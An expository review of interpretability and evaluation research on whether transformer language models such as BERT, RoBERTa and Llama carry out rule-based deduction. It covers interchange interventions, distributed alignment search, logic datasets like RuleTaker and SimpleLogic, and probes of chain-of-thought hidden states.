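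An image task shows why the choice of test inputs matters. The top-left digit in a grid of four handwritten digits determines which of the other three is the answer, and the training data leave out certain digits in certain positions. A network with ordinary training had 99.1% accuracy and 88.8% IIA on the training grids, but 0% accuracy and 20.6% IIA on grids with the missing combinations. Tests on familiar inputs alone would have suggested that the network largely followed the program. Interchange intervention training raised accuracy on the new combinations to 93.9% and IIA to 94.9%.

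This method shows that a standard network can carry out a given program. It can't show that BERT learns the program from ordinary fine-tuning.

### Searching for rotated subspaces

Copying a whole vector may copy too much. Take the earlier example of a vector with one number for the word relation, r (+1 for "narrower"), and one for negation, n (+1 with "not"), where r × n = +1 means entailment. Suppose the network instead stores the two facts mixed, with r + n in one number and r − n in the other. A pair with "not" and a narrower word has the vector (2, 0). A pair without "not" and with a broader word has (−2, 0). Copying either the whole vector or just its first number from the second pair into the first changes both facts, so the answer remains entailment. The program would change only the word relation and return neutral, so the swap fails even though the network follows the rule.

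Distributed alignment search (DAS) solves this problem by learning which directions to swap. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe how it works. The network's weights stay frozen, and the search adjusts a rotation of the vector space until swaps along a chosen number of the rotated axes produce the program's answers. The swap can be written as

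h′ = h_b + RᵀR(h_s − h_b)

where the rows of R are the chosen axes, at right angles to each other and each of length 1. In the example, a single axis pointing in the direction (1, 1) is enough. The swap gives (0, −2), which means r = −1 and n = +1, so only the word relation has changed.

The original test of DAS used a small network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if both pairs match or both differ. A natural program for this task first checks each pair for equality and then compares the results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that the researchers could not find the program's variables in any groups of individual neurons, but found them after a rotation. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment, rotations worked much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones. This would normally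 suggest that the network had finished comparing the pairs by that layer.

### When the mapping does the work

Sutter and colleagues then replaced the rotation with a flexible nonlinear mapping, and the drop in the third layer disappeared. They argue that this problem is general, and they prove that, under a few assumptions, any program for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task if the mapping is unrestricted. The most important assumptions are that the network never gives two inputs the same vector and that every possible answer results from some vector at each layer.

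MoNLI illustrates roughly why. If each example has its own vector, a flexible enough mapping can recognise the example and translate its vector into two parts, the word relation and a label that identifies the example. A swap combines the relation from one example with the label of another. When the two examples have different word relations, no real example has this combination, so the mapping can translate it back into any vector that makes the network give the program's answer. Because the mapping then contains the rule, the network can pass the test without containing it.

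The problem also occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". With a nonlinear mapping, IIA was close to perfect for untrained models with random weights. Two small trained models that could not do the task also matched the program. However, on the equality task, IIA for a program that only stores the first object stayed at about 50% under every mapping they tried, although this may only mean that their mapping was too small.

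A powerful enough tool finds the rule in any network, the same problem that arises in the debate over strong and weak probes. One response is to allow only rotations. For the sentences about Juana and Kristi, the IIA of linear mappings rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did, and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify the restriction in general, since networks may store some facts nonlinearly.

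Geiger, Harding and Icard give a different reply. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. They accept that even a contrived mapping shows that the network implements the program in a minimal sense, because it tells a researcher how to control the network. But they deny that every such mapping explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should let us predict what happens with new inputs. If a child judges correctly whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and we explain this by the equality program, we expect the child to judge correctly whether two arrows match too.

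If we accept this reply, "the network implements the program" means very little by itself. But the reply doesn't weaken the claim that a model derives its answers from a rule, because that claim covers all inputs to which the rule applies. It also suggests a practical test, which Sutter and colleagues ran. IIA was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in the mapping's training data. New sentences that reused the training names had not revealed the problem. For MoNLI, the mapping would have to work with new words, not just new sentences about dogs and buildings.

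Allowing only linear mappings does not remove every illusion either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear mapping can combine two directions that are unrelated in the model's own processing, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the answer. Suppose the first number in a vector records whether the subject of a sentence is a man (−1) or a woman (+1), and has no effect on the verb. The second number makes the verb plural if it is positive. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so their vectors might be (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). Replacing the man's component along the direction (1, 1) with the woman's gives (0, 0.5), which makes the verb plural, as if the model had a rule that women take plural verbs.

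Sutter, Yao and colleagues found this false rule in a real language model, Pythia-1B, when they used slightly more flexible mappings than rotations. They also found a more plausible candidate in Llama 3.1 8B, a state that seemed to record whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. Copying it from "18 and 11" to "27 and 64", for example, should change the answer from 91 to 81. But when they removed the two dimensions involved, the model still solved 98.8% of the additions, compared with 99.1% before. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. The model therefore doesn't seem to need the state that appeared to control its answers, although other parts of the network may have compensated.

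Neither objection applies directly to the MoNLI experiment, because its swaps copied whole vectors and used no learned mapping that could be fitted to the program. However, the researchers did choose the location and the subsets after seeing results.

### What a complete demonstration would require

A full test of the MoNLI rule would swap both the word relation and the state that records "not". Geiger and colleagues swapped only the word relation. Copying the other state from a sentence with "not" into one without it should reverse the answer and leave the word relation unchanged. Changing both at once should leave the answer the same. Researchers would also have to decide whether the rule is supposed to cover every downward monotone context. If it is, the swaps should also work between sentences with "not" and sentences with "no".

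Researchers should fix the location and the mapping using one set of words and sentence patterns, then measure IIA on another. Running the same search on a network with random weights would show how high an IIA the mapping can produce by itself. Researchers should also test rival programs in the same way, such as one that tracks only whether the hypothesis has a general or a specific word. If a rival matches the network equally well, the swaps have not identified the rule, even if IIA is high.

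Erasing the state should also damage the answers, which would help rule out cases like the carried one. Errors offer another check, because Geiger, Harding and Icard require that a state which represents something can also misrepresent it. After its extra training, BERT still got 10% of the held-out MoNLI pairs wrong. If an error occurs because the state represents a narrower word as a broader one, copying in the state from a pair with the correct relation should repair the answer. The same swap should not help if the error lies in a later step. A program that correctly separates these two kinds of error explains more than one that accounts only for the model's correct answers.

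Researchers could check every case for the network that adds three digits, since 1,000 inputs allow only 1 million swaps for each variable. The number of possible English sentences is unlimited, so for NLI even a perfect IIA would come from only a sample of cases. It would support a rule the way repeated successful predictions support a scientific theory.

For LogBERT, the soft-logic rules that Jo and colleagues wrote could serve as the program, with entailment, contradiction and causation as intermediate variables. A researcher would run the model on a statement that entails its claim, copy the internal state for entailment into a run on a statement that does not entail its claim, and check whether support rises as much as the rules require. But LogBERT would have to depart from those rules to label some arguments correctly, such as the one that concedes a claim about films before attacking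 it. Testing whether the model derives such answers from rules would first require writing rules that produce the correct labels.

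## Tests of rule-based deduction on new datasets and proof steps

A rule covers every input of the right form, so a model that derives its answers from a rule should do as well on new kinds of problems as on problems like those in its training data. Testing this requires only problems with known answers, not access to the model's internal states. Ordinary NLI suits the test poorly because the right label often depends on background knowledge and annotators' judgement. Researchers have therefore created artificial problems in which the text states every fact and rule.

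### RuleTaker

In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) generated rule-based deduction problems in simple English. The dataset and the models they trained on it are both called RuleTaker. Each problem has up to 16 facts, up to nine rules and a statement to label true or false.

One problem includes the fact "Bob is big" and the rules "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green". The first rule shows that Bob is rough, and the second shows that he is green, so the proof has two steps. Any statement that does not follow from the text counts as false. For example, "Bob is kind" is false because the only rule about kindness requires someone to be young and round, and nothing in the text implies that Bob is young.

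A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on proofs of up to three steps correctly labelled 98.8% of four-step problems and 97.6% of five-step problems. It seemed to have learned a step that it could repeat more times than its training required. A model trained on proofs of up to two steps scored only 71.1% on three-step problems and a below-chance 37.2% on five-step problems.

Clark and colleagues also deleted one sentence at a time from problems with provable statements. If every proof needs the deleted sentence, the answer should change from true to false, and the model's answer did in 81% of these cases. In the other 19%, the model still answered "true", so something other than a proof must have led to its answer. Deleting an irrelevant sentence left the answer unchanged more than 99% of the time.

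On the hardest of several hand-written rule sets about electrical circuits, the model trained on the longest proofs scored 76.7%, while a model trained on single steps scored 97.5%. Clark and colleagues traced most of the errors to a type of question that was rare in the training data. The longest-proof model's accuracy was lower still when crowdworkers rephrased RuleTaker's facts and rules in more natural English, at 66.6% overall and 25.4% on four-step proofs. Adding rephrased problems to the training data of a similar model raised the overall score to 98.8%. Clark and colleagues conclude that such models can imitate a formal reasoner's answers, but leave open whether they are reasoning.

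### The same problems, sampled differently

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) removed all differences in wording. Their problem set, SimpleLogic, uses one fixed template, and all its facts and rules are about which adjectives apply to a person called Alice. The adjectives have no meaning beyond what the rules give them. A problem has 5 to 30 adjectives, each rule has one to three conditions, and proofs take up to six steps.

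The researchers first wrote weights for BERT by hand to show that it can solve these problems. With these weights, the first layer sorts the text into facts and rules. Each later layer applies the rules once and adds the resulting conclusions to the known facts. The last layer also passes the result to the [CLS] vector. With 12 layers, this BERT solves every problem that needs up to ten steps.

They then trained ordinary BERT models on problems sampled in two ways. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random and works out what follows. The "labels first" method decides which adjectives are true, then adds facts and rules that agree with this choice. Both methods can produce any SimpleLogic problem, though with different probabilities. The table gives accuracy in per cent by number of proof steps.

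| Training data | Test data | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training on both kinds of data did not solve the problem. The model scored 95.6% on six-step problems of the kinds it had seen, but 55.2% on problems from a variant of the labels-first method that creates more alternative proofs.

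Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT has not learned to reason, and their results do show that these models don't follow the rules of deduction across all of SimpleLogic. But the rules-first model scored above 99% on proofs of up to two steps under both sampling methods, so it may have learned a procedure that works for short proofs and guessed on longer ones. Zhang and colleagues object that it never reached 100% even on short proofs. That seems weak evidence against this, since a network could approximate the right procedure and still make a few errors.

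### Why the statistical features are hard to remove

The number of rules in a problem helps BERT guess the answer. Adding a rule can make a statement provable but never unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to have more provable statements. In the rules-first data, the statement is provable in 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. The cues that HANS targets come from how people write examples, whereas this one follows from logic itself and will appear in almost any dataset not designed to avoid it. Its strength depends on the sampling method, so a model that relies on it makes more errors when the method changes.

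The obvious remedy is to discard provable problems until each number of rules has as many provable as unprovable ones. But of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules, this leaves only 339, compared with 6,822 problems with 38 rules. The model would then see few problems with many rules. To avoid this, researchers must generate more problems before discarding any. If a share p of the problems with a given feature is provable and p is above one half, they need

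k = 0.5 / (1 − p)

times as many. Zhang and colleagues generated ten times the usual number of problems, 5.6 million in all, to balance the data up to 80 rules. Going up to 110 rules would have required more than 100 times as many.

Training on the balanced data raised accuracy on six-step labels-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%. The original model scored 95.5% on ordinary six-step problems but 88.3% on balanced ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap entirely to the model's reliance on the number of rules. However, the model trained on balanced data also scored lower on balanced problems (94.4%) than on ordinary ones (97.0%), so the gap is probably also partly due to the balanced problems being harder.

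Other features remain after this correction, and combining them makes p more extreme. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% of the statements are provable. The share rises to 97.5% if the rules also have a certain average length, and to 99.1% if there are also exactly 58 rules. By the formula, balancing these groups requires about 5, 20 and 56 times as many problems. There may be many more features that nobody has thought to check.

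Editing problems is more efficient than discarding them. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, paired problems with near-copies that had the opposite label, made for example by removing a rule that the proof needs and adding a similar one that doesn't help. This reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the label from 0.277 to 0.019. Niven and Kao had used the same idea earlier, negating claims to balance their argument data.

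Vompa and Tammet trained small eight-layer transformers on rules-first problems and tested them on labels-first ones. The near-copies raised the accuracy of direct answers by about 7 points on proofs of up to six steps and 9 points on longer ones, but only in models also trained to write out the deductions. Models without this training showed no clear gain on the shorter proofs. In models with enough layers, direct answers became almost as accurate as written deductions, even on problems that were larger or sampled in other ways. Direct answers remained clearly worse on proofs longer than those in the training data.

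So statistical features don't necessarily prevent a transformer from learning a good approximation of deduction. But the method needs a program that can work out the correct label of every edited problem, and no such program exists for ordinary NLI. Also, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve all problems of this type in a single pass. Anyone who claims that such a model derives its direct answers from these rules should therefore state the maximum proof length.

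### Probing a model on other logic datasets

A model could fail on a new dataset simply because its classification head expects different labels or wording. Pirozelli, José and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models*, avoided part of this problem by training new probes for each dataset. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Origin | Labels | Average words | Training problems |
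|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | Written by people | True, false, unknown | 64 | 1,003 |
| LogicNLI | Templates edited by hand | Entailment, contradiction, neutral, paradox | 212 | 16,000 |
| RuleTaker | Templates edited by hand | True, false | 100 | 27,363 |
| SimpleLogic | Generated by a program | True, false | 467 | 11,341 |

After comparing 21 models, they chose RoBERTa-large for closer study and fine-tuned a separate copy on each dataset. These copies reached 64.7% on FOLIO, 72.7% on LogicNLI, 99.8% on RuleTaker and 90.8% on SimpleLogic. They then removed the classification heads, froze the models and trained probes on the final [CLS] vectors. Linear and three-layer probes gave similar results. The table shows the best probe accuracy in each case.

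| Model | FOLIO | LogicNLI | RuleTaker | SimpleLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 32.9 | 25.5 | 50.0 | 61.2 |
| Fine-tuned on LogicNLI | 36.6 | 68.0 | 69.4 | 62.1 |
| Fine-tuned on RuleTaker | 40.3 | 36.0 | 99.4 | 62.9 |
| Fine-tuned on SimpleLogic | 32.9 | 25.4 | 51.0 | 92.4 |
| Most common label | 35.3 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Fine-tuning on LogicNLI raised probe accuracy on RuleTaker by 19 points, and fine-tuning on RuleTaker raised it on LogicNLI by more than 10. Fine-tuning on RuleTaker also raised accuracy on FOLIO, but this gain is less certain because it amounts to about 15 problems in FOLIO's validation set of only 204. Fine-tuning on FOLIO raised accuracy on LogicNLI by less than two points, which is not surprising because FOLIO has so few training problems.

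Pirozelli and colleagues conclude that the models acquired little or no general ability to reason logically and mostly learned statistical features of each dataset. This seems too strong for RuleTaker and LogicNLI, because differences between their labels limit how much could transfer. RuleTaker mainly requires a model to tell whether a statement follows from the text. In LogicNLI, the statement follows under two of the four equally common labels, "entailment" and "paradox" (where its negation also follows). A vector that encoded only whether the statement follows, even perfectly, would therefore allow at most 50% accuracy. The observed 36.0% is almost halfway between guessing (25%) and this limit.

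The labels also limit transfer in the other direction. If neither a statement nor its negation follows, LogicNLI labels the pair neutral. RuleTaker labels the statement false, or true if the statement is itself a negation, such as "Bob is not kind". Clark and colleagues designed about half of their questions to be of this type, split equally between true and false. If a vector encoded only the correct LogicNLI label, a probe would perform at chance on that half, so its overall accuracy would be about 75%, a little above the observed 69.4%.

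These calculations make the transfer look more substantial, but they don't show that the models transferred logic. Both datasets come from templates, so both models could have learned the same cue, such as whether the statement's adjective appears in the conclusion of a rule. The experiment had no control for such cues.

The results for SimpleLogic support Pirozelli and colleagues better. Its labels have the same meaning as RuleTaker's and its rules are simpler, yet training on either dataset helped little with the other. Pretrained RoBERTa's vectors already allowed 61.2% accuracy on SimpleLogic, perhaps because they reflect the number of rules. Input length complicates the interpretation, because RoBERTa can process at most 512 tokens and the researchers cut off longer inputs. SimpleLogic problems average 467 words, and punctuation takes up further tokens, so many probably lost part of their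 text. Rewriting short SimpleLogic problems in RuleTaker's wording would show whether the models failed because of length, wording or the deductions themselves.

Pirozelli and colleagues also probed the [CLS] vector at each layer of the fine-tuned models. Accuracy stayed close to that of the pretrained model in the lower and middle layers and rose sharply only in the last few. SimpleLogic was the only dataset where accuracy also grew somewhat in the first layers, which could reflect a simple feature such as the number of premises. The researchers take the late rise as further evidence that fine-tuning taught the models features of the datasets rather than general reasoning.

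But a model that reasons perfectly could show the same pattern. The BERT that Zhang and colleagues built by hand carries out one deduction per layer at tokens other than [CLS] and passes the result to [CLS] only in the last layer, so a probe on its [CLS] vector would find nothing until then. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to look for intermediate conclusions, such as "Bob is rough", at the tokens where the model might store them.

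### Recovering proof steps from attention

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, looked for proof steps in attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Their probe uses the attention that the question pays to each statement, averaged over the attention heads in each layer. One classifier predicts which statements the proof needs, and another predicts where each needed statement belongs in the proof tree. Both simply copy the labels of the most similar examples. The score is

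S = (F1 − F1 of a random network) / (1 − F1 of a random network)

so 0 means that the model's attention is no more informative than that of a network with random weights, and 1 means perfect recovery.

The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model was tested on ProofWriter, a dataset similar to RuleTaker, with four solved examples in the prompt. For one-step proofs with four statements to choose from, the probe scored 0.45 for finding the needed statements and 0.93 for placing them in the proof tree. With 24 statements, these scores fell to 0.09 and 0.80, while LLaMA's accuracy fell only from 95% to 86%. A fine-tuned LLaMA answered every problem correctly, but the probe scored only 0.17 for finding the needed statements among 24. The model must have used those statements somehow, so averaging over the attention heads may have hidden where.

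Hou and colleagues kept only proofs of at most one step, which makes the high scores for placing statements in the tree less impressive. In such a proof, the facts are presumably at the bottom of the tree and the rule is above them. A probe could then succeed if the model's attention merely differs between sentences that begin with "if" and other sentences.

To relate the probe to LLaMA's answers, Hou and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 64 to 128 problems and calculated LLaMA's accuracy and both probe scores for each. Accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the score for placing statements and at 0.27 with the score for finding them. The number of irrelevant statements in a problem probably does not explain this result. If problems with fewer irrelevant statements were easier for both the model and the probe, the two probe scores should also be correlated, but the correlation between them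 was close to zero. Some other kind of difficulty might still explain the result.

Hou and colleagues limited their test of whether a model uses these attention patterns to a simpler task, in which GPT-2 had to find, for example, the third-smallest of 16 numbers. Disabling the 10% of attention heads that focused most on numbers of a particular size greatly reduced accuracy. Disabling 40% of those that focused on particular positions made little difference. This shows that GPT-2 needs the first group of heads, but any method of finding the third-smallest number has to compare sizes, so the result is weak evidence about whether GPT-2 follows the steps in the proposed tree.

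*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) gives better evidence that training can produce a step-by-step procedure. It describes a transformer that finds a path through a tree by moving up one level per layer. The attention heads responsible, called "deduction heads", do much the same job as the layers in the hand-built BERT, but they arose through training. The task is purely symbolic, so it is unclear whether models learn similar procedures for deductions in ordinary language.

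### Hidden states during written reasoning

The failures of BERT and RoBERTa do not set a limit on current models. Some write proofs in formal languages such as Lean, and a separate program checks these proofs line by line. Current models can also write down an intermediate conclusion and reread it later, so the number of layers no longer limits the length of a proof. But the program checks only the text, so a correct proof does not show how the model's hidden states led to each line or whether its final answer depended on the earlier lines.

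Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this dependence by inserting an error into one step of a model's written reasoning and deleting all the later steps. They measured the margin m between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the best wrong one, and calculated how much the error reduced it:

100 × (m before − m after) / |m before|

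One task was PrOntoQA, a set of multi-step deductions. Errors in the written reasoning reduced the preference for the correct answer by an average of 84.3 in Llama 3.1 8B and 20.6 in DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, so both models relied on the written steps to some degree. In Gemma 2 9B, which answered 99% of the problems correctly, errors increased that preference by an average of 52.5.

Ye and colleagues infer that Gemma computes its answer first and then writes the steps to justify it. But if Gemma ignored the steps, the result should be close to zero. A large negative value means that the steps do affect the answer, in an unexpected way. Deleting the later steps may have contributed to this value, and deleting them without inserting an error would show how much.

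In the same study, probes recovered the number of open brackets from Gemma's hidden states with 82% accuracy in a bracket-matching task, although Gemma solved none of the problems when it wrote out its reasoning. The researchers took the correct labels from the written steps, so the probe may only have detected a number that had just appeared in the text. The result therefore doesn't establish that Gemma encodes information it fails to use. For PrOntoQA, the probes predicted the final answer, which doesn't show whether the hidden states encode the intermediate conclusions.

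In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) copied hidden states from a model's written reasoning about school arithmetic problems into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with written reasoning and 8.7% without. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one copied state led to the right answer, including many where the written reasoning had gone wrong. The researchers conclude that hidden states can contain the information needed to solve a problem even when the written reasoning is wrong.

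The 99.5% figure overstates how much the states contain, because the researchers tried every token of the reasoning at about half the layers. For reasoning of about 180 tokens, that is nearly 3,000 attempts per problem. When they replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still led to the right answer. A copied state may often work just by making the model write out its reasoning. This would explain why states from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded more often (33.6%) than those from the last quarter (22.0%), when the model has usually calculated more of the solution. It would also explain why states from verbs worked better than states from the results of calculations.

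*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* extended this method to 25 tasks, including logic puzzles and Boolean expressions. It probed for states that lead to the right answer and tested each probe on the other tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the probes for Llama averaged 0.84 on their own task, 0.71 on other tasks that need the same type of reasoning and 0.65 on the rest. So the useful states have something in common across tasks, but much of what the probes detect is specific to one task.

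The researchers then calculated a direction for each question from its successful and unsuccessful states. Pointing the model's hidden state in this direction raised Llama's accuracy on immediate answers from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it reasoned in writing. The researchers needed the correct answers to decide which states counted as successful, so the gain doesn't mean that Llama had already solved the extra problems. In a true-or-false task, the successful states for a question may just be those that make the correct word more likely. Averaging the directions over all questions in a task removed the benefit, as expected if half of them pointed towards "true" and half towards "false". The averages also failed on tasks with many possible answers, so there is no sign of a single direction that makes the model reason correctly.

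Written reasoning also gives a model more computation, regardless of what the words mean. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, cites experiments in which meaningless filler text preserved much of the benefit on some tasks. Wang argues that researchers should vary the written steps, the hidden states and the amount of computation separately. Based on current evidence, Wang considers the hidden states the best place to look for a model's reasoning, but treats results from probes alone as only suggestive.

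Interchange interventions on individual proof steps would be a more direct test of rule-based deduction. Suppose a model has written "Bob is rough" in the problem about Bob, who is also round. A researcher could replace the hidden states for "rough" with those for "young" from another proof, without changing the text. Under the problem's rules, anyone who is both young and round is kind, so a model that applies the rules to its stored conclusions should now answer "true" when asked whether Bob is kind. As a control, the researcher could swap in the states for an adjective that appears in no rule, and the answer should stay "false".
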